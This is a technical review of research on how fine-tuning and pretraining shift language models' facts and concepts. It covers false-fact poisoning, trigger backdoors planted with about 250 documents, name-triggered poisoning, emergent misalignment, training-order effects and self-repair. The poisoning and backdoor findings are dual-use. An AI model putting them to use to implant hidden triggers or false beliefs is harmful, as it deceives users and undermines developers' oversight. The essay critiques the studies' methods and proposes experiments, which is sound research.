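LL is the sum of the natural log probabilities of an answer's tokens. Suppose a model gives the true answer "puck" a probability of 0.60 and the false answer "ball" 0.03. Then ΔLL is −0.51 − (−3.51) = 3.0. If training changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.50, ΔLL falls to −2.3 and the false answer becomes more likely than the true one. Longer answers tend to have a lower LL, so zero isn't exactly neutral for a pair like "migraine" and "cluster headache". Changes in ΔLL during training are therefore safer to interpret than its sign.

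The table shows how often the models preferred the planted answer. It also gives the 3B model's average gap at the end of training, which is the final score of the true answer's first token minus that of the false answer's first token. The last column gives the gap calculated for a model that learned only how often each answer appeared in the training texts. At 10% false text, for example, that gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2.

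| False text | Planted answer preferred | Average gap, 3B model | Gap from frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | above 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | above 55% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

Learning the frequencies would explain much of this pattern, without any special bias toward false answers. But at 50% and 90%, the average gap favours the false answer more than the frequencies do. The gap also varies widely between questions. At 50%, the average favours the false answer even though the models preferred that answer less than a third of the time.

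The percentages are uncertain. In the study's first version, from 2025, models gave the planted answer 21–28% of the time at the lowest ratio, mostly over 60% at the middle one, and 79–91% at the two highest. Both versions show a steep rise, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

As the ratio rose, false answers replaced true ones. The share of ambiguous answers, which match neither the true answer nor the planted one, stayed roughly stable (in the first version it fell). It should have grown if poisoning had mainly confused the models. With 10% false text, 64% of the 3B model's answers were correct, 8% were planted and 28% were ambiguous.

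When all the text was false, most of the change came early. The 3B model's average gap was +0.5 at step 100, −4.8 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610. When half the text was false, the gap was only −0.6 midway through training. *Layer of Truth* reports that preferences flipped abruptly between checkpoints, but the regular checkpoints were more than 1,000 steps apart, so a fairly gradual change could look like a jump.

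### Where in the model the answer changes

To see where the false answer took over, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the activation after each layer as if that layer were the last. In the 36-layer 3B model, the average gap stayed near zero until about layer 24. It fell steeply in the final layers whenever at least half the text was false.

*Layer of Truth* interprets this as a failure to maintain a correct belief that survives in the earlier layers. That goes beyond the evidence, because an average near zero does not show a preference for the truth. The middle layers gave similar readings at step 100, before the false text had much effect, so the logit lens may be unable to detect the preference there, as in He and colleagues' example of "The keys to the cabinet". CKA, the similarity score for sets of activations, also fits this interpretation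 poorly, because it dropped between clean and poisoned checkpoints in the earliest layers as well as the last ones.

The researchers also used activation patching, copying healthy activations into the poisoned model, and rescued up to 56.8% of the corrupted answers. That figure may include answers that improved without becoming correct, because they scored patching by how far the gap moved. Still, the result suggests that the poisoned model's remaining layers could often use a healthy activation. The patch itself may have supplied the fact, so the result doesn't show that the model had kept it.

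### How far the false answer spreads

A model might learn to repeat a false answer to one form of question and still give the true answer to others. *Layer of Truth* tested ten prompt formats and reports that answers to fill-in-the-blank and true/false prompts switched from true to false at the 10% ratio, while answers to a direct question switched only at 100%.

The hockey example makes this comparison doubtful. One fill-in-the-blank answer counted as flipped describes the object as "a small, hard disc made of vulcanized rubber", which is a puck. Before any poisoning, the model had already answered the yes/no version incorrectly and given "42" in response to a prompt that asked for structured data. Some of the apparent differences between formats therefore come from scoring or from the model's trouble following instructions.

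The researchers also gave poisoned models a question along with the models' own false answer and asked for the reasoning. Early in training, the models produced fluent justifications. After 100 steps of training on 90% false text, the 3B model explained why the striped relative of the horse is the okapi. It correctly said that okapis live in the rainforests of central Africa and eat leaves, but it also said they have the zebra's coat.

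The model seems to have attached a new fact to an old concept. If it had only started calling zebras "okapis", it should have described an animal that lives in open grassland. But this is one example, and the prompt supplied the false answer, so a model that just follows its prompt could have written the same explanation. At later checkpoints, the explanations often turned into repetition or forum-style chatter, but the false answers remained.

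The shift also carried over to questions in Russian, which is better evidence that the models had learned a changed fact and not just an English phrase. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed little, so there is no sign that their general treatment of truth had shifted. However, the scores started at only about 0.25, which left little room for a fall.

Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, also fell, and training for so long on a narrow set of texts was probably enough to cause the drop. *Layer of Truth* attributes it to the poisoning, but a 3B control model trained in the same way on unpoisoned text lost 0.15–0.17 by its later checkpoints. The poisoned 3B models lost 0.12–0.16 on average, from a starting score of 0.529.

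The narrow training data is also the study's main limitation. The corpus contained only the chosen items, whereas in realistic training a false claim would appear among much unrelated text. Each run also kept its ratio fixed, so none increased the share of false text gradually. The study shows that repeated false text can change an answer, but not whether a gradual increase would change it less noticeably or more completely.

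### Testing whether the model uses the new fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used more varied training data and tested the results more thoroughly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on 40,000 documents that supported one false fact, along with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They did this for each of 24 false facts, one of which was that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

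The models used most of these false facts in tasks that never mentioned them. The cake model, for example, relied on the higher temperature when it wrote software for an oven. The models also generally defended plausible false facts through a four-turn debate with another model. Telling a model the false fact in a prompt produced similar behaviour at first, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged.

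A model doesn't need a new concept to go beyond repeating a false fact. A model that has learned a different baking temperature can work out the consequences with its old concepts of cakes and ovens. Some of the consequences may also have been in the training documents, which described a world where the false fact was true.

Training implanted false claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Probes could also distinguish this kind of implanted claim from genuine knowledge.

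*Layer of Truth* seems to show the opposite, since common facts, such as which animal runs fastest, flipped most easily there. Different tests may explain the difference. Raising the probability of "tiger" as an answer is easier than making a model defend it, so ΔLL could flip while the model still uses the old fact in other tasks.

### Tracing a change from one use of a word

Unlike a changed fact, which affects particular answers, a changed concept affects which cases belong together. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) presents a simple way to see how a model groups cases, by altering one use of a word and measuring how far the change spreads.

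In their example, they take the sentence "A duck quacks" and train the model to prefer the meaningless word "glam" to "duck" in that position. This usually takes between one and five steps. They then measure the effect on other sentences containing "duck", without training on them:

R = ln[ (p̃(glam) / p(glam)) × (p(duck) / p̃(duck)) ]

Here p is a probability before training and p̃ is the same probability afterwards. Suppose that in "The duck led her ducklings", the probability of "glam" rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the probability of "duck" falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Then R = ln(10 × 2) = 3.0. In a sentence about roast duck where neither probability changes, R is 0. R equals the fall in ΔLL with "duck" as the correct answer and "glam" as the incorrect one, so the two studies measure change on the same scale.

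The clearest numbers are for the ending "-er", which has different functions in "teacher" and "taller". Rozner and Shain trained RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, to drop the ending in one sentence. The average effect was 1.73 on sentences with the same kind of "-er", or about a 5.6-fold rise in the odds of the altered form, and 0.003 on sentences with the other kind. In a network with random weights, the change spread mainly between words that shared tokens, whatever the function of the ending.

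The method also separated word senses. For "square", changes spread mostly within each of four senses: the shape, the company, a town square and a square number. Across 20 ambiguous nouns and five models, the spread distinguished same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs with an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for untrained networks.

These boundaries form during pretraining. In Pythia 1.4B, Rozner and Shain studied sentences such as "I know who the man liked", in which "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". At step 512, a change to one such sentence spread about equally to other sentences of this kind and to similar sentences without a missing object. From about step 2,000, it spread more to sentences of the same kind, and the difference grew with training. The model had begun to treat these sentences as a group, even though they look quite different.

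For a given model, one can draw a concept's boundary around the uses that change when training changes one of them. Training on a false statement could also change uses within that boundary that the training text never mentioned. Kaplan and colleagues found something similar when training on the invented "Bergadena" damaged answers about real cities.

Researchers could also use the tracer to help distinguish a changed fact from a changed concept, by applying it to copies of a model from before and after training on false text. If a change to "puck" spreads to the same uses in both copies, the concept's boundary probably hasn't moved, but if it also spreads to ordinary uses of "ball" after the training, the boundary has moved. Rozner and Shain did not try this. They studied English grammar and word senses rather than facts, and started from the original model for each change, so their results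 don't show whether boundaries stay the same after thousands of successive changes. The tracer was also less accurate for words made of several tokens.

### The number of false texts or their share

Slowly feeding a model false text among much larger amounts of ordinary text should do very little if the share of false text determines the effect, but it could eventually change the model if the number of false texts matters more.

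*Layer of Truth* can't separate the effect of the share of false texts from the effect of their number, because its runs were all about the same length and a higher share always meant more false texts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, but for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

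Researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the amount of clean text in proportion to model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so a more than twentyfold difference in share had little effect.

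Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. Smaller training steps did require more repetition, though far from proportionally more. Reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth in GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number needed from about 20 to 90.

They also continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, varying the spacing between poisoned batches. The number of poisoned texts again largely determined the result, so clean batches in between did not cancel the effect. But these runs lasted only a few hundred steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened during longer training on clean text. If poisoned texts were spread thinly over months of training, their effect might therefore weaken between batches.

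Clean text can strengthen poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of Qwen3-8B that had instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests included another name or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

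Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provided a contrast. The name and the task always appeared together in the poisoned lists, so the model couldn't tell from those lists which one went with German. It could learn from the ordinary lists that it wasn't the task. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared at both 0% and 100%. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, but it also depended on what the model learned from the ordinary lists.

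Neither backdoor study involves a fact the model already knows, so they offer limited evidence about drift. Training on clean text that never includes the trigger does little to weaken the backdoor. By contrast, ordinary text keeps repeating that Paris is the capital of France, and each repetition counteracts the effect of a false text about Marseille. The balance between the two effects depends on how often each kind of text appears relative to the other, as in the one-weight example.

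Whether false statements replace a known fact therefore probably depends on their share of all statements about that fact, not their share of all the training text. Occasional false claims about the capital of France would have to compete with frequent true ones. False claims about an obscure fact, appearing just as rarely, could make up nearly all the training text on the subject, in which case the outcome may depend on the number of false texts. Testing this would require holding the number of false texts fixed while separately varying the amount of unrelated text and the number of true statements about the same fact.

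## Whether many small steps give a gradual shift or a sudden one

"Slow drift" can mean that each step is small, that the process takes a long time, or that the model responds smoothly. Small steps and a long duration describe what someone does to the model, and neither guarantees a smooth response.

In the toy example of a thousand equal pushes, the probe's score for False A rose evenly, but its verdict flipped suddenly around step 500. Recording only the verdict would therefore have made a gradual shift look sudden. The flip came from how the probe converts a score into a verdict, but a network's own response can also be uneven, as Gupta and colleagues found with the weekday circle.

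A long process can be just as uneven. In the grammar experiment by Luo and colleagues, the representations of the deleted forms barely changed for a very long time and then deteriorated.

### A jump within a single training step

Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden, so the fact flips in *Layer of Truth* may be less abrupt than they appear. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) avoided this problem in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* by measuring their models after every training step. They fine-tuned five models on ten sentences in which the correct next word has a close competitor. In one sentence, the correct word is "longing" and the competitor is "yearning".

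Let G be the cosine between the two words' vectors. Early in training, the gap ζ between the two words' scores grows at a rate of roughly

dζ/dt ≈ η(1 − G)

where η is the learning rate. For "longing" and "yearning", G is 0.85, so the gap grows by about 0.15η per step. For a pair with G = 0.30 it grows by 0.70η, almost five times as fast. Training on near-synonyms can therefore go on for some time with little visible effect.

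In some of Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's runs, nearly all the change in their main measure, which combines the predicted probabilities with the similarity between words, came in a single step. Jumps also occurred in several sentences under LoRA, which left the word vectors fixed, so a sudden rearrangement of those vectors cannot explain these jumps. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the jump lies entirely in the softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities.

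The LoRA test rules out a rearrangement of the word vectors, but not a jump in the layers before the softmax, because LoRA was still changing those. The softmax is also smooth. With two options, moving a probability from 12% to 88% requires the gap between their scores to change by about 4. If that happens in one step, the step had a large effect on the scores, even if the learning rate seemed small. Recording the final activation after each step would show whether it had jumped too.

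### A formula for accumulating evidence

Bigelow and colleagues derived a formula for how steering and examples in the context combine to change a model's behaviour. They call it a belief-dynamics model, where "belief" means the probability that the model acts on one concept, such as a particular personality, rather than the alternative.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. Let c be the concept, c′ the alternative and x the context. In logarithms, the odds after reading the context are

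log[p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log[p(c) / p(c′)] + log[p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, the model's leaning before any examples. The second is the evidence from the context.

If every example fits c and counts equally against c′, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, N. In practice, later examples add less. Suppose the nth example adds A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up N examples then gives approximately

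∫₀ᴺ A·n^(−α) dn = [A / (1 − α)] · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ stands for A/(1 − α).

Steering enters through the assumption that the model represents the concept as a direction. A logistic probe then reads the log-odds from an activation v as w·v plus a constant. Replacing v with v + m·d adds m(w·d), which is the same for every text. With a for w·d and b for the prior, the full formula is

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

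and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The two concepts are equally likely when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This example uses a prior of −6 and evidence equal to the square root of N (α = 0.5 and γ = 1). The last two columns add a steering term of +2.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds, steered | Probability, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
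| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.98 |

Steering moves the midpoint from 36 examples to 16. The same steering raises the probability by 0.10 after 4 examples and by 0.38 after 16, so its effect on the probability depends on how many examples the model has already seen.

The unsteered columns also show that a behavioural test can miss much of a shift. After 16 examples, the log-odds have risen from −6 to −2, two-thirds of the way to the midpoint, but the probability is still only 0.12. Researchers can therefore catch a shift earlier by tracking log-odds, or a difference in log-likelihood such as ΔLL, than by counting changed answers.

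The shift in this example is fairly gradual, since the probability never rises by much more than two percentage points per example. It looks more abrupt on a graph whose horizontal axis doubles N at each mark. If the prior is −60 and the evidence is ten times the square root of N, the midpoint is still 36 examples, but the probability rises from 0.07 at 33 examples to 0.92 at 39. The same formula can therefore produce a gradual or a sudden shift, depending on how strong the prior and the evidence are.

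### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes/no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The context contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a particular personality. They used five personalities that models don't normally adopt, and varied the number of these examples and the strength of steering.

For Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a, b, γ and α to the average behaviour, then predicted results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personalities. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Predicted and observed midpoints correlated at 0.91–0.97 in the three smaller models. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to show.

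These figures are impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but the test was not very demanding. The held-out steering strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fitting, and many S-shaped curves would predict such points well. A good fit doesn't show that the model performs anything like Bayesian inference.

The data were also averages over 100 random sequences of examples, and averaging can hide sudden changes. Suppose the model's answers change abruptly in every sequence, but after 20 examples in one, 31 in another and 45 in a third. The average over many such sequences would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than raw data, so it may be a poor guide to how suddenly a model's answers change in a single conversation.

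The steering term has limits as well. Under very strong steering, the probability moved back toward 50% regardless of the examples. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. The formula also assumes that steering adds the same amount in every context, which did not hold in Lampinen and colleagues' chakras conversation.

The formula's main limitation for studying semantic drift is that it keeps both concepts fixed. It describes a model moving from one personality to another without requiring either personality to change its meaning. It therefore supports the claim that small pushes add up and can suddenly change behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence about whether they can redefine a concept.

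### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, sometimes makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they disagree about whether it sets in suddenly or gradually during training.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues argued for a sudden change in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible correction, whose path through training is easy to follow. According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the models learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The change appeared in both the trained weights and the models' behaviour, across several model families and sizes.

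Part of the evidence is a measure of how sharply the correction turns during training. It takes the correction's vector at step t, together with its values five steps earlier and five steps later, and computes

cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t)

On a straight path, the two differences point in opposite directions, so the result is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. The measure doesn't depend on distance, so it can show a sharp turn when the vector has hardly moved.

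In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also reversed the order, and tried corrections of rank 1 and rank 32.

The misaligned behaviour appeared as expected, but the internal transition was not reliable. In the rank-1 run, the turning measure spiked around step 200 of the first phase. It did not recur in later phases, and Rao and colleagues found no match between the spike and the rise in harmful answers. Their curves went up and down throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse.

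This is good evidence that the spike is not a reliable sign of misalignment. It is weaker evidence that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own runs, because Rao and colleagues tested one base model, mostly on one kind of data. They also appear to compare the spike in the rank-1 run with the harmful answers in the rank-32 run. This may just be a writing error, but it makes the mismatch harder to assess.

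Their result on recovery is more instructive. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model almost immediately, and further risky advice did not make it misaligned again. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could make the model misaligned again, so the apparently sudden and lasting change was largely a side effect of answer length.

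### A late start is not necessarily a sudden one

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code to study when misalignment begins. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

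In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference from the copy trained on secure code stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. This is late relative to learning the task, but eight steps is very few in most training.

The checkpoints were about five steps apart, too far to distinguish a jump from a steep rise. Schreiber and Goldstein also dated the start of misalignment by when the model's difference from the secure-code copy became statistically significant. A difference that grows steadily from the first step will still become significant at some particular checkpoint.

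The delay was not universal either. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice scored as misaligned, on average after 39% of the task learning. Harmful medical advice overlaps with the test questions about safety and harm, so learning the task was nearly the same as failing the test.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual relationship in most of their runs, with misalignment increasing steadily as the logarithm of the training loss fell. Misalignment can still rise rapidly over training steps if the loss drops quickly.

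The way answers are scored can also make a gradual shift look sudden. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if an automated judge scored its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. If every answer stayed coherent but its alignment score started at 60 and fell by one point per training step, the average score would fall evenly, but the share of misaligned answers would stay at zero for 30 steps and then jump to 100%. Real answers vary, which makes the jump less steep but doesn't remove it. Small question sets also add noise. Zhang and colleagues found that apparent differences between runs of 16–17 points on a set of 24 questions shrank to about 1–4 points on sets of 200 or more.

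Some models' behaviour clearly gets worse within a short stretch of training. The evidence for a matching jump inside the model comes mainly from Turner and colleagues, and Rao and colleagues' results are a reason not to generalise from it. Even a confirmed jump in the trained correction would not show that a concept's meaning had changed, since the model might only have become more likely to use a concept of harmful advice that it already had.

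### Whether the route matters

Path dependence means that the way a model is trained affects the result, even when the final settings are the same. If only the total amount of training mattered, delivering it slowly or suddenly would produce the same model.

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. DPO's β setting controls the trade-off between fitting those preferences and staying close to the original model. Pollanen trained one copy of Mistral-7B for 200 steps at β = 0.01 and another for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

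The copies that had passed through the higher setting did worse on logic questions. Their average score, the difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers, was −0.12, compared with +0.29 for the direct route. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes fewer assumptions, gave p = 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs. The difference had the same sign in all five seeds, so it is probably real.

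However, the worse route was also twice as long. Another 200 steps at β = 0.01 might have done the same damage without any training at 0.02, but Pollanen did not report that comparison. The logic score also came from only three questions. The result shows that more training of this kind made the model worse, but not whether the order of the settings contributed.

Pollanen calls the higher β "stronger pressure", but in the usual derivation of DPO, a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. This difference makes it harder to read the experiment as a strong push followed by a weak one.

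He also trained separate copies at 13 values of β. The logic score changed smoothly in Qwen1.5-7B, but in Mistral it rose above zero only within a narrow band. The peak in that band was just 0.16, and at a nearby setting the score had a standard deviation of 0.13 across seeds, so some of the sharpness may be noise. Each copy started from the original model, so these runs don't show how one model changes over many small steps.

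### The same data in a different order

There is a more basic reason to expect the route to matter. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, studied models trained on the same two data sources in opposite orders. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients on sources A and B, and let H_A and H_B describe how those gradients change as the weights move. A step on A changes the gradient that the next step on B will use. Working this out for both orders gives

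θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B)

where θ_AB is the setting of the weights after A and then B. Halving the learning rate reduces the difference to a quarter.

In the one-weight example, true texts pull w toward 0, false texts pull it toward 1, and w starts at 0.5. With a learning rate η of 0.1, a true text followed by a false one takes w to 0.45 and then to 0.505. The opposite order takes it to 0.55 and then to 0.495. The two final values differ by 0.01, which is η².

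Small steps make the order of the texts unimportant only if true and false texts are mixed. With a learning rate of 0.001, alternating true and false texts keeps w within 0.001 of 0.50, whichever comes first. But 1,000 true texts followed by 1,000 false ones leave w at 0.70, and the opposite order leaves it at 0.30.

Training order has a detectable effect on real models. Across four language models, Sweeney could tell which of two trained models had come from which order in 92% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But the effect on overall performance can be tiny. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) used the same selected training examples in three different orders, and the resulting models differed by only about 0.4% in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

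*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets in sequence, and probes could then tell material in the first dataset from material in the last with about 85% accuracy. When training mixed all six datasets from the start, the probes did no better than chance. A probe might therefore distinguish a model that learned a false fact recently from one that learned it gradually, even if both use the fact in the same way.

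### An equal-dose test

Nobody seems to have tested whether slow delivery has an effect of its own. An experiment to test this would give copies of one model the same total exposure, either slowly or all at once, and compare them at the same endpoint.

Souly and colleagues came closest, with backdoors. They varied both how often poisoned batches appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. When each poisoned batch contained more poisoned texts, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text. If so, spreading a fixed number of poisoned texts over more steps is more effective, at least over the few hundred steps they tested.

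The schedule also affected how long the backdoor lasted. Three versions all worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different rates during clean training. One weakened faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Three cases are too few to reveal a rule, but they show that a backdoor's success at the end of poisoning doesn't determine how well it survives clean training.

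Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the same risky financial advice while raising and lowering the learning rate in different patterns. On the larger question sets, a run with a lower training loss never scored more than about four points better on alignment than one with a higher loss, so no schedule did much to prevent misalignment. But a typical run lasted only about 300 steps, and all the runs used the bad data throughout.

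Schreiber and Goldstein lowered GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But taking smaller steps without taking more of them also reduces the total movement, which may explain the drop in misalignment. A test of step size would need to keep the total movement the same.

A proper test could train copies of a model on the same 10,000 texts about a set of facts, varying only the position of the 500 false texts. The last column of the table gives the final weight in the one-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a starting weight of 0.

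| Schedule | Position of the false texts | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | One in every 20 texts | 0.05 |
| Late block | The last 500 texts | 0.39 |
| Early block | The first 500 texts | 0.00 |
| Control | None, with true texts in their place | 0.00 |

The late block has a far larger effect than the spread schedule, and the early block a smaller one, because of how recently the model saw the false texts. To remove this effect of timing, researchers could divide the run into 20 equal slots and train a separate copy of the model for each slot, with the false block placed there. In the one-weight example, the average over all 20 copies is 0.05, the same as the spread schedule gives.

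This provides a baseline for a real model. If the spread copy shows the same shift in log-odds as the average of the block copies, the effects of the false texts add up and delivering them slowly adds nothing. A larger shift would mean that spreading the texts out makes them more effective, and a smaller shift would mean that it makes them less effective. This comparison alone would not explain the difference.

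The details matter because they have caused problems in earlier studies. True and false texts should be the same length, as Rao and colleagues' experience shows. The learning rate should stay constant, or late texts would count for less. The Wilcoxon test can reach p < 0.05 only with at least six seeds. Checkpoints should be closest together around the midpoint of the shift, and researchers should record individual runs as well as averages.

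At the endpoint, researchers would also need to run the four tests for a change of meaning on related cases that the false texts never mentioned, because two copies of the model could give the same false answers even if only one had regrouped those cases.

A separate version could test small steps by cutting the learning rate to a tenth and taking ten times as many steps. The model would then see either each text ten times or ten times as many texts. It would be worth running both, since it is unclear which counts as equal exposure. By Luo and colleagues' scaling rules, the slower run should shift the model's answers just as far in both cases, while noise does less damage to its other representations.

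## Whether models resist an imposed shift or compensate for it

If slow training moved a concept less than the same training done all at once, the model might have counteracted the small steps. Experiments show that models recover from several kinds of damage, but this does not establish that they also resist slow drift, because nearly all of the damage was abrupt and "recover" means quite different things in different experiments.

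### Four outcomes

Suppose one component of a model adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and the other components together add 2. A researcher pushes the first component's contribution down toward 1. If nothing counteracts the push, the total falls from 6 to 3 and the model answers wrongly. The table shows four other outcomes.

| Outcome | Pushed component | Other components | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
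| No movement | Stays at 4 | Stay at 2 | Correct throughout |
| Reversion | Falls to 1, later returns to 4 | Stay at 2 | Wrong, later correct |
| Compensation | Falls to 1 and stays there | Rise to 5 | Correct |
| Correction visible only in the output | Falls to 1 and stays there | Stay at 2 | Wrong, then corrected in the text |

Reversion and compensation can produce the same answer, so a researcher has to measure the pushed component to distinguish them. No movement is easy to confuse with a push that was too weak, so the researcher has to show that an equal push moves something else. In the last outcome, nothing inside the model compensates for the push before the model writes a wrong answer, but that answer then becomes part of the context for a better one. All four outcomes can be partial, and real cases often combine them.

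### Self-repair within a single run

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is an early example of a model that compensates. It does so when completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and three of the model's heads move the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing all three changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads, which have little effect while the main three are working, compensate for most of the loss.

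McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour when they disabled whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ran the model normally and recorded each layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. They then ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with the output it gives on a different prompt, let the later layers run on the altered activation, and recorded those layers' direct effects again.

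In one example, ablating layer 18 increased the direct effect of layer 20. The late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer somewhat, also lowered it less after the ablation. Across 1,209 prompts, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

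Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models and used ordinary text instead of selected facts. They defined

self-repair = (change in score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is the difference, 0.3. The study found self-repair for many heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the right token scored higher without the head.

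Part of the effect comes from simple arithmetic. Before the output, the model divides its final activation by a number S that is proportional to the activation's length. Ablating a useful head usually shortens the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · (old score) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

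If the old score is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling has made up 0.19 of the lost 0.5, even though no other component has changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also warn that an ablation can put a model in a state that no real text would produce, so some self-repair may be a by-product with no function.

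### A counterweight that was there all along

Removing a component completely can't show whether other components switch on only when it fails or respond in proportion to any change in it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) separated these possibilities in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by weakening a signal in measured amounts. They asked four models to judge whether statements were true, using pairs that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to different doses λ of their normal signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is the signal of the opposite statement.

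They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose a direction has own = 1 and γ = −3. Normally it contributes −2, so it works against the verdict. When the signal is gone, it contributes 1. In an ablation study, the model would appear to have recruited the direction, even though only the signal changed and the direction's response to it stayed the same. With own = 3 and γ = −3, the direction would contribute nothing normally and 3 after the ablation, so it would look like a dormant backup. The backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore don't by themselves contradict the straight-line account.

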